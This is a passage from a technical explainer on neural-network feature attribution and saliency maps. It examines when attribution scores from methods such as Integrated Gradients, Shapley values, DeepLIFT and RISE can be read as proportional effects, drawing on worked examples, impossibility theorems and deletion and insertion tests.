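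Thresholds can cause the opposite error, making scores too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), the DeepLIFT paper, uses the example of $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, which stays at 0 until $x$ reaches 10. At $x = 9.9$, gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 0. At $x = 10.1$, the score is 10.1, about a hundred times the output of 0.1. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give the true change of 0.1 at $x = 10.1$.

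In large networks, the gradient can also vary with changes to the image that are too small to see. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a copy with faint noise, which looked identical to the original. A network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for one pixel, measured as a fraction of the largest gradient in the map, fluctuated strongly. The ratio between two gradients can therefore differ between images that look identical. The researchers propose averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies. They had no correct map to compare the results with and judged them by eye, so the experiment shows that averaging gives cleaner pictures, but not that it gives more accurate ratios.

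### Redundancy

Integrated Gradients solves the problems above because each of those functions is additive. It can't solve the problems that arise when features interact.

Two features are redundant when either one is enough to produce the output. When both inputs of $\max(a, b)$ are 1 and the baseline is zero, occlusion gives each a score of 0 because removing either one leaves the output at 1. Yet removing both lowers the output to 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 each, which add up to the correct total, but it would be wrong to infer from them that removing one input halves the output.

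Scores can also jump between redundant features. Suppose a network computes $\max(a, b)$ and the baseline is zero for both inputs. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, because $a$ is larger all along the path from the baseline. If $b$ rises to 1.1, the scores become 0 and 1.1. The Shapley values change only from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.5 and 0.6.

The error grows with the number of copies. Suppose a network recognises a zebra from any one of ten stripes, so that the class score is the maximum of ten inputs, all equal to 1. Each stripe has a Shapley value of 0.1. Nine stripes together have 90 per cent of the attribution, but removing them leaves the score at 1, and only removing the tenth as well reduces the score to 0.

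Ancona and colleagues found signs of redundancy in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space inside the ring, but occluding one pixel at a time did not. They then set pixels to mid-grey, one after another, in the order of each method's scores. The occlusion order changed the output faster at first, but the Integrated Gradients order overtook it after about 20 pixels. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that the network's output drops when many of them change together.

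### Joint necessity

Features can also be useful only in combination. In the product $x_1x_2$, for example, removing either input eliminates the whole output. With ten factors, all equal to 1, each Shapley value is 0.1, but removing any one factor still eliminates the whole output. The score therefore understates the effect of a single removal tenfold, whereas for the ten stripes it implies a loss that does not occur.

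A network can contain both patterns at once. Take

$$ab + \min(c + d,\, 1) + 0.8e$$

with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. The first term needs both of its inputs, the second needs only one, and the third doesn't depend on any other input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on all five scores.

| Input | Score | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing it with its partner |
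|---|---|---|---|
| *a* or *b* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* or *d* | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| *e* | 0.8 | 0.8 | no partner |

The scores of $a$ and $c$ are equal, but removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $c$ does nothing. Even the ranking is wrong for single removals, since $e$ has the highest score but removing $a$ has a larger effect. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which of the inputs that score 0.5 belonged to which term.

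Some methods also have trouble with combined features. For $\min(a, b)$, where removing either input brings the output to zero, DeepLIFT's standard rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading and added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, to approximate Shapley values more closely. Multiplication can also break DeepLIFT's completeness. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \times \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ outputs 2 for inputs of 3 and 1, but the version of DeepLIFT they analysed gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4. They advise against using it on networks that multiply signals, such as the recurrent networks once common for text.

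### The baseline changes the ratios

Gradient times input gives black pixels a score of 0, as does any method that multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and a black baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

Even in a linear model, the ratio between two pixels' attributions can depend on the baseline. Let $p$ be a pixel of the ball and $q$ a pixel of the background, with black as 0 and white as 1, and let the class score be $2(1 - p) + q$. In the image, $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, so the score is 3. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the ball and 1 to the background. A white baseline gives 2 and 0, and a mid-grey one gives 1 and 0.5. All three results are exact, because each attribution equals the drop in score when that pixel is painted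 in the baseline's colour. They differ because each baseline uses a different colour to represent an absent pixel.

Some researchers average the output over plausible contents for the missing patch, inferred from its surroundings, instead of using a fixed baseline. Ancona and colleagues say this is extremely slow and improves results only marginally. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline has a class score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output itself. Two baselines can both pass this check and still produce different ratios, because it constrains only the total.

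In 2017 this dependence caused some alarm about saliency maps in general. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST digits with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. They made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white 0, and adjusted only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had identical weights, gave identical outputs for corresponding images and classified 98.3 per cent of them correctly.

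The gradients were identical too, but gradient times input gave different maps. For example, if a neuron computes $2x$, a white pixel, with $x = 1$, scores 2. After the shift, the neuron computes $2x + 2$ and the white pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0. A black pixel's score goes from 0 to −2. The maps from LRP and from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changed in the same way. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map for both networks, because the value of black shifted with the image.

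Kindermans and colleagues could make that baseline fail too by adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant number, and the checkerboard then appeared in the map. They also calculated a shift designed to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit. If they had added the same pattern to the baseline, Integrated Gradients would have given the original scores in every case, because the gradients and the distances from the baseline would have stayed the same. The experiment is best read as a warning against fixing the baseline as a number without checking which colour it represents.

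### Watermarks and lightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores reflect what a network has learned or merely what stands out in the picture. They trained classifiers on three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none.

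To check that the networks used the clue, the researchers measured how often a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the informative watermark did so 92 per cent of the time on similar images, but 79 per cent of the time when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark did so about 89 per cent of the time on all three kinds of test images.

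The researchers then computed saliency maps for the same test photographs with and without a watermark. They divided the average absolute score of the pixels in the watermarked area by that of all pixels in the image. A ratio of 2 means the pixels in that area received twice the importance of the average pixel. For test images of cats, Integrated Gradients gave the following averages.

| Watermark during training | Test images with watermark | Same images without it |
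|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.89 | 1.11 |
| Equally on cats and dogs | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Never | 2.44 | 1.17 |

The highest value came from networks trained on images without watermarks. The results were similar for the other four methods (two variants of LRP; Gradient SHAP, a randomised relative of Integrated Gradients; and Deconvolution, which sends only positive signals back through the network). Across the methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the measure, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge detector that doesn't use the network gave the watermark a value of 1.79 on the cat images.

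In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, using 15,000 photographs of each, and changed the lightness of whole images. They encoded colour as hue, lightness and saturation, and measured how much of the attribution went to lightness. For every method except Deconvolution, lightness scored higher in brighter test images and lower in darker ones, whether or not it had been a clue in training.

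Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous image structure affects attribution scores far more than informativeness does. Their data support this for the small convolutional networks they trained, but a watermark can affect the class score without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, with the ranking figure dropping from 90 to 85 per cent. Some of the importance their maps gave to the watermark may therefore have been accurate. The study didn't compare the attribution scores with the watermark's effect on each image's class score, so it isn't a direct test of proportionality. The measure also uses absolute values, so positive and negative attribution scores that would cancel in a signed sum both add to the watermark's importance.

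Another result suggests that the baseline matters. The researchers repeated the experiment with inverted encoding, in which 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks. Methods that multiply by the distance from zero would be expected to do this, because inverting the encoding changes a baseline of zero from black to white, and the pale watermark is close to white. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, as the edge detector did.

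### Logits and probabilities

Sarpong and Commey define the output being explained as a logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a number between 0 and 1. The choice changes the ratios of removal effects because the conversion from logits to probabilities saturates.

With two classes, the probability of one class is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its logit minus the other's. Suppose an image has three regions and each adds 2 to $z$ regardless of the others, so their effects on $z$ are additive. The table shows the effect of removing them from an image with a confident prediction (initially $z = 6$) and from one with a borderline prediction (initially $z = 0$).

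| Regions removed | Drop in *z* | Drop in probability from 0.998 | Drop in probability from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0.016 | 0.381 |
| Two | 4 | 0.117 | 0.482 |
| All three | 6 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

When the prediction is confident, removing two regions lowers the probability more than seven times as much as removing one, so the regions look redundant. In the borderline case, removing one region lowers the probability three quarters as much as removing all three, so the regions look jointly necessary. Scores of 2 for each region are proportional to the changes in $z$, not to the changes in probability.

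Applying an attribution method directly to the probability does not solve this. Let $z = 4a + 2b - 2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. This reproduces the earlier two-class example, in which removing $a$ changed the probability nearly 5 times as much as removing $b$. Integrated Gradients applied to the probability gives $a$ a score of 0.58 and $b$ a score of 0.29, a ratio of exactly 2. The ratio is the same as for $z$ because the gradient for $a$ is twice the gradient for $b$ at every point on the path.

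When several classes share evidence, the features that matter most for a logit can even differ from those that matter most for the probability. Suppose a two-class network gives a photograph a logit of 4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". A patch of fur adds 2 to both logits, and a snout adds 1 to the dog logit only. Removing the fur lowers the dog logit by 2, twice as much as removing the snout. But the difference between the two logits is still 2, so the probability of "dog" stays at 0.88. Removing the snout instead lowers that probability to 0.73.

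### From scores to a picture

Even correct scores usually go through several more steps before anyone sees them. In a colour image, attribution methods score each pixel's red, green and blue values separately. Ancona and colleagues added the three scores, while Clark and colleagues averaged their absolute values. The table shows how common steps affect simple examples.

| Step | Scores before | Scores after | Are the ratios preserved? |
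|---|---|---|---|
| Add the colour channels | (3, −2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | Yes, for whole pixels |
| Add their absolute values | (3, −2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | 5 and 2 | No |
| Take each pixel's absolute value | −4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | In size, but not in sign |
| Clip at 10 | 50, 10 and 5 | 10, 10 and 5 | Only up to the limit |
| Divide by the largest score | −2, 2 and 4 | −0.5, 0.5 and 1 | Yes |
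| Rescale minimum to 0 and maximum to 1 | −2, 2 and 4 | 0, 0.67 and 1 | No |
| Enlarge a grid by copying cells | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | Yes, between cells |
| Enlarge a grid by interpolation | 1 and 3 | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 | Only at the original points |

Adding the scores of a pixel's three color channels gives their score as a group, so if the scores are proportional for groups, the sum is the right number for the pixel. Taking absolute values before adding breaks this proportionality. A region with scores of 5 and −5 has a total of 0, but its absolute scores add up to 10, so it looks important despite having no net effect.

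Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures of gradients for ordinary photographs. Brightening a pixel of a ball may support the class "ball" if the ball is pale on a dark background but count against it if the ball is dark on a pale background, so the sign of the gradient depends on the lighting. They also recommend clipping at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme gradients can otherwise leave almost the whole map black. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives about 500 pixels the same maximum colour, even if some of them have many times the score of others.

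Colours in different maps can't be compared when software rescales each map separately. To compare two classes in one image, such as a cat and a dog, Smilkov and colleagues scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. Suppose the original scores run from 0 to 4 in the first map and 0 to 40 in the second. A pixel that scores 2 in the first and 20 in the second has a difference of 0 after scaling, although its second score is ten times its first.

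Enlarging a coarse map adds detail that the method never measured. If Grad-CAM produces a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. Copying a cell's value to all its pixels keeps the ratios between cells but gives no information about individual pixels. Interpolation produces a smooth patch of colour whose intermediate values come from the distances between cell centres rather than from the network.

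The last step assigns a colour to each number. If the colour's intensity is proportional to the score, the image file still preserves the ratio. On a scale from blue through green to red, no colour looks like twice another, so a reader would need the legend to recover the ratio.

### How people read the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, measured how people read colour intensity in sentences. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short reviews each, with every word shaded red at a random intensity, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one of the words was to the model.

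Colour strength had by far the largest influence on ratings, which rose with it except near the maximum. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words cover a larger coloured area. They were lower in long sentences, higher for strongly positive or negative words, and higher towards the end of the session. The rating for a given colour also depended on how it ranked among the colours in its sentence. One participant reported seeing four shades and choosing 3 because the word seemed to have the third darkest. Some participants treated very pale words as having no colour, and so read a small contribution as none.

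The effects of word length and sentence length appeared again in a German version with 25 participants. In a third experiment, 60 people rated sentences coloured according to Integrated Gradients scores, and word length and colour rank still influenced their ratings. Schuff and colleagues also replaced the colours with bars, which have a visible zero and take up the same width for every word. The bars removed the effect of word length but not of rank.

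These ratings show that two words with the same colour can seem unequally important, so readers are unlikely to recover exact ratios from shading. The ratings cannot show whether a colour twice as strong looks twice as important, because a rating of 6 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much as a 3.

Neighbouring colours also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a strongly coloured word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York". Strongly coloured neighbours outside the phrase made it seem less important. In a second experiment, they used Shapley-based scores from a real language model and divided them all by the largest, so that the colours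 kept their ratios. Neighbours still affected the ratings, although within phrases the influence now came from the word on the right. Word length has no direct counterpart in images, because pixels are all the same size, but relative judgements and the influence of neighbouring colours could well occur there too.

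## What can be proved about inferring a pixel's effect from its score?

Even a reader who has the exact scores, rather than colours representing them, usually wants to know something the method did not compute, such as whether the class score would rise if a pixel became slightly brighter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large family of methods, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values that usually averages over many baselines.

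### A test with two hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves when a feature changes, for example that making a pixel brighter by up to 0.1 raises the class score, or that it lowers it. The user chooses between them by applying a rule to the attribution scores. The rule can be simple, such as choosing "raises" whenever the pixel's attribution score is positive, but it can also use the scores of all pixels or include a coin flip. The same framework covers detecting a spurious feature, such as the watermark on the dog photographs, and algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision.

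Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which "rises" is true, $H_0$ the set for which "falls" is true, and $h(\phi)$ the probability that the rule chooses "rises" when it sees the scores $\phi$. The rule has two success rates, both measured on the model where it does worst:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big(1 - h(\phi(f))\big)$$

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Someone who ignores the map and says "rises" with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. A rule therefore beats guessing only if the two rates add up to more than 1.

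The theorem requires the method to be complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores sum to the output for the image minus the average output over the baselines. Linear means that if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its term were the whole output. This condition is different from the linearity axiom.

The class of models must also be moderately rich. Roughly, it must contain models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and can be adjusted freely elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions with a few kinks are enough, and neural networks can represent those. Under these conditions, the sensitivity and specificity of any rule add up to at most 1.

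This is a worst-case result. A rule may still do well on the networks people actually train, but we can't conclude that it will just from knowing that the model is a neural network and that the method is complete and linear.

### Four models with the same score

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-input model, where the input is 0.1 and the baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The four models below use the same setting. Each model's graph connects the outputs shown with straight lines.

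| Model | Output at −1 | at 0 | at 0.1 | at 0.2 | at 1 | Average output | Score | Effect of raising the input to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.24 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | +1 |

With a single input, completeness alone determines the score, which is the output at 0.1 minus the average output. In model B, the area under the line is −0.02 between −1 and 0, 0.02 between 0 and 0.2, and 0 after that, so the average is 0 and the score is 0.1. All four models have the same score, although the output rises in A, falls in B, stays flat in C, and rises ten times as fast in D as in A.

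Suppose a rule outputs "rises" with probability $p$ when the score is 0.1. It is then right about model A with probability $p$ and right about model B with probability $1 - p$, so its worst-case rates cannot add up to more than 1.

The construction also works for an image with many pixels. In an additive model, we can change only the term for one pixel. We give that term whichever behaviour the hypothesis requires near the pixel's current value, then raise or lower it further away until its average over the baselines returns to its original value. Every pixel then keeps its score, so the whole map is the same under both hypotheses. This is easier with a single baseline image, because only the output at the baseline value has to stay fixed.

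### What this means for ratios

For additive models, complete and linear methods give the exact effects of removal, so interactions do not cause this failure. It occurs because the user is asking about something other than removal.

Suppose a model adds two terms, one following model A's curve for the first pixel and the other following model D's curve for the second, and both pixels are at 0.1. Their scores are equal, and replacing either pixel with random baseline values lowers the output by 0.1 on average, so the ratio of the scores correctly gives the ratio of the removal effects. But brightening the second pixel by 0.1 raises the output ten times as much as brightening the first by the same amount. If the second pixel had model B's curve instead, brightening the two pixels would change the output in opposite directions.

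When features interact, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values do not determine the ratio of removal effects either. Take

$$t\,ab + (1 - t)\min(a + b,\, 1)$$

with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. For $ab$ alone and for $\min(a + b, 1)$ alone, both methods give each input a score of 1/2. By the linearity axiom, they also do so for the combination, whatever the value of $t$. But removing $a$ lowers the output from 1 to $1 - t$, so the removal effect is $t$, which can be any number. Adding a second pair of inputs with its own number $s$ gives four equal scores, while the effects of removing one input from each pair are in the ratio $t$ to $s$. Two equal scores are thus compatible with any ratio of removal effects.

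The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour near the input determines their behaviour everywhere. Dividing a pixel's score by the difference between its value and the average baseline gives its weight, as long as that difference isn't zero. The theorem also does not apply when a user wants to know the quantity that the method computes. For example, an occlusion score is the effect of covering a patch, so a user who wants to know that effect can read it directly from the score.

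The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds on very local questions. Suppose the gradient for a pixel is $g$ and the second derivative of the output with respect to that pixel never exceeds $L$ in size. The gradient then correctly predicts whether the output rises or falls for any change to the pixel smaller than $2|g|/L$, but a user who doesn't know $L$ can't tell how far the prediction holds.

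### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods in experiments. They plotted ROC curves, which show how sensitivity trades off against false alarms as the user changes the score needed for a "yes"; random guessing gives a diagonal line. They conclude that once someone has defined the task concretely, evaluating the model many times can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

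For the question about brightness, this means drawing new values for the pixel at random from the range of interest, running the model on each altered image and comparing the outputs. With 2,000 values, the observed share of changes that raise the output is within about 0.03 of the true share with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for any model.

At that rate, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 100 million evaluations, so the approach suits a few chosen pixels or regions better than a whole map. But if the user wants to know the effect of one specific change, such as painting a patch grey, a single extra evaluation gives the exact answer.

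### How simple must the model be?

Linear models are exempt, unlike neural networks. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) examine the models between these two, for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it lets the user rule out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone does not rule out.

One of their cases is the decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about feature values. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can take to reach an output. SHAP scores are informative about trees whose depth has a known limit, but not about trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores for an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate any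 finite set of points that share no feature value with the input in tiny boxes and give them any outputs, without affecting the scores.

The same holds for additive models whose terms are trees of unlimited depth. Günther and colleagues call additive models the prime example of models on which SHAP should count as successful, because it recovers each term's contribution exactly. Even so, those contributions provide no information about the model's predictions on other inputs.

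Gradients become informative when both the slope and its rate of change are bounded. A bound on the slope alone is not enough. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to the function $x$ changes the output by at most 0.001, but the slope, which was 1 everywhere, now varies between 0 and 2. This fits the SmoothGrad experiment, where invisible noise made a pixel's gradient fluctuate.

Attribution scores count as informative if they rule out even one pattern of predictions. So even where Günther and colleagues show that scores are informative, a user can't infer that a pixel with twice the score has twice the effect.

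Their framework also covers features that always vary together. Suppose two pixels, $a$ and $b$, always have the same value, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both are now 0.8. The models $a$ and $(a + b)/2$ give identical predictions on all real data. SHAP gives the pixels scores of 0.3 and 0 for the first model and 0.15 and 0.15 for the second, because it also runs the models on inputs where the pixels differ. The ratio of the scores therefore depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of a related but separate limit. When features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, because equally good models can produce different rankings.

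### Completeness against local dependence

Bilodeau and colleagues connect their theorem to an older result from Srinivas and Fleuret's *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it divides the space of images into regions and applies a single linear function within each. What Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence requires all images in a region to get the same saliency map, determined by the weights and constant of that region's function. The gradient meets this requirement. They proved that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness in general.

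Completeness in the usual sense conflicts with weak dependence. If a region's function is $3x_1 + x_2$, the output is 8 at (2, 2) and 16 at (4, 4). With a fixed baseline, completeness requires the scores to sum to different totals at the two points, but weak dependence requires the scores to be the same at both.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove a stronger result, because their definition of completeness requires only that some formula, not necessarily a sum, recovers the output from the map and the image. With $D$ pixels, the linear function in a region has $D$ weights and one constant, but the map has only $D$ scores, so two different functions must share a map, and no formula can recover both from it. The argument holds only if the scores vary continuously with the weights. Otherwise, a contrived method could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits.

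Their example shows how the conflict affects ratios. The function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | Integrated Gradients | Ratio of scores | Ratio of effects of a small increase | Ratio of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
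| (4, 4) | 10 and 6 | 1.67 | 3 | 1 |

All three inputs lie in the region where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret find it counter-intuitive that $x_2$ scores higher at the first point, the two score equally at the second, and $x_1$ scores higher at the third. The scores change because the path from the baseline first crosses the other region, where the output is more sensitive to $x_2$, and that part is a smaller share of a longer path. Setting either input to 0 brings the output to 0, so the two removal effects are always equal. Integrated Gradients matches them only at (2, 2).

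Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to give scores to the constants inside the network as well as to the pixels. For a ReLU network with constants $b_k$,

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

They call the two sets of terms together the full gradient. It is complete and satisfies weak dependence in their sense, though it is no longer a saliency map. Its pixel scores are also not proportional to the effects of removing pixels. For $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the full gradient assigns the whole output of 1 to the outer constant and nothing to $x$, although setting $x$ to 0 reduces the output to 0.

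Srinivas and Fleuret combine the terms into a saliency map called FullGrad. In a convolutional network, each constant acts at many positions, so its terms can be drawn as an image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each image to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the images and adds them up. The rescaling alone loses the original ratios. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the result is approximate and, like any other saliency map, cannot have both properties.

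### Starting again without the axioms

Another response is to question the axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive, and that even natural adjustments to them lead to contradictions. For example, one might want a pixel to score zero whenever the output doesn't depend on it near the image, even if it does elsewhere. This conflicts with completeness for a model that outputs 1 if a pixel's value is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. If the baseline is −5 and the pixel's value is 3, completeness requires the scores to sum to 1, but the pixel should score zero because small changes to it don't affect the output.

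They also prove that if a method satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and the linearity axiom, its scores equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model change the scores only slightly, the remainder is at most $L_x d M/2$, where $L_x$ measures how much the scores can change when the model changes, $d$ is the number of pixels and $M$ is the largest curvature of the model. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this to suggest that such methods all give similar attributions.

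For image classifiers, the bound is weak because it grows with the number of pixels and because ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature isn't defined. One proposed fix is to smooth the kinks and let the smoothed network approach the original, but $M$ then grows without limit as the bends sharpen. The earlier example $\min(a, 1) + b$ shows that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input can disagree completely about a pixel.

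Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only the linearity axiom and build scores from the simplest models they can find, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. A user first decides what scores such a model should get. Since sums of many small boxes can approximate any continuous function, linearity then extends the choice to all continuous models, provided that nearly identical models get nearly identical scores. The score of feature $j$ becomes a weighted average, or more generally a weighted sum, of the model's outputs over all possible inputs:

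$$\phi_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

The user chooses the weights $\mu_{j,x}$, which may be negative. In the introductory example with two features, a feature's score is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other ranges from 0 to 1.

This choice gives the wrong ratio even for a linear model. For $2a + b$ with both inputs at 1, the score of $a$ is $2 + 0.5 = 2.5$ and the score of $b$ is $1 + 1 = 2$. RISE produces the same scores for this model. Both scores include an offset of 1.5, which is the model's average output. Subtracting it gives 1 and 0.5, which restores the ratio of 2.

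Taimeskhanov and Garreau find weights that give $w_jx_j$ for a linear model without a constant. With these weights, the score for feature $j$ is the model's output when all other features are set to zero. If the model has a constant, every score includes it. For example, if the model is $2a + b + 10$ and $a = b = 1$, the scores are 12 and 11, a ratio of 1.09, even though $a$ contributes twice as much as $b$.

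Giving up completeness also doesn't help answer the question Bilodeau and colleagues asked. When there is only one input, the average in the introductory example has nothing left to average over, so the score is the model's output. Models A to D all output 0.1 at the input, so they would again be indistinguishable.

The framework can express proportional scores. If the user gives a weight of 1 to the image and −1 to the same image with pixel $j$ replaced by its baseline value, $\phi_j$ equals the effect of removing that pixel. But the user has to choose those weights, which requires first deciding which effect the scores should be proportional to. The scores for a group of pixels would add up to the effect of removing the group only if the output were additive. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's construction usefully makes the choice behind an attribution explicit, but it does not justify reading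 attribution values as proportional contributions.

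## Do measured changes in the output track the scores?

Theorems about the worst case don't show how well attributions perform on networks that people actually train, so researchers test this by altering an input, rerunning the network and comparing the change in the class score with the attributions. Some tests use only the order of the attributions, some use the differences between them, and a few depend on their ratios.

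Suppose an image has three regions and a class score of 6. Removing each region on its own lowers the class score by 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The effects are additive, so removing all three lowers it to 0. Attribution scores of 1, 2 and 3 would be proportional to these effects, and so would scores of 2, 4 and 6.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the attribution method of that name and two tests that have since become standard. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant value, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed. The result is the area under this curve, which is small when the probability falls early, as one would expect if the highest scores belong to the pixels that matter most. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in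 the same order, so a large area is better.

The two tests hide pixels differently for practical reasons. When pixels appear on a plain canvas, their outline can look like an object, so a classifier might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem for insertion. It works less well for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

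Both tests use the saliency map only to order the pixel changes. In the example, with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the third region is removed first, then the second, then the first. The class score falls from 6 to 3, 1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.39 when the starting value is scaled to 1. Scores of 11, 12 and 13, or of 1, 2 and 1,000, give the same area. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves both areas unchanged, so these tests can support a ranking of the regions but not the ratios between their scores.

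In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) multiplied all the scores in a saliency map of a bird photograph by a number and then applied the softmax function, which replaces each score by its exponential and divides by the total. Softmax turns scores of 1 and 2 into values with a ratio of 2.7, or 148 if the scores are first multiplied by 5. Larger multipliers concentrated the colour in an ever smaller spot, but the areas under the deletion and insertion curves stayed the same despite these changes in the ratios.

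RISE had the best results on both the deletion and insertion tests in the experiments of Petsiuk and colleagues. On ImageNet photographs and the ResNet50 network, its average deletion area was 0.108 and its insertion area 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Yet RISE adds an offset to its scores even for the linear model $2a + b$, where it gives a ratio of 1.25 instead of 2. A method can therefore do best on these tests even though its ratios are wrong for a simple linear model.

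The same ranking doesn't always score best on both tests either. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion, while more diffuse maps score better on insertion. Its explanation is that deletion removes pixels from the original image and so tests images close to it, whereas insertion adds pixels to a baseline far from the original, where secondary evidence still helps.

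### One region at a time

Gomez and colleagues wanted a test that uses the values of the scores. They call a map perfectly calibrated if, for any two of its elements with scores $S$ and $S'$ and effects $v$ and $v'$ on the class score,

$$\frac{S}{S'} = \frac{v}{v'}$$

This is proportionality for single regions. To measure how close a map comes to it, they proposed Deletion Correlation, which works as follows.

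1. Sort the regions of the map from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Mask them one after another, without restoring any, and run the network after each step.
3. Record how much the class score drops at each step.
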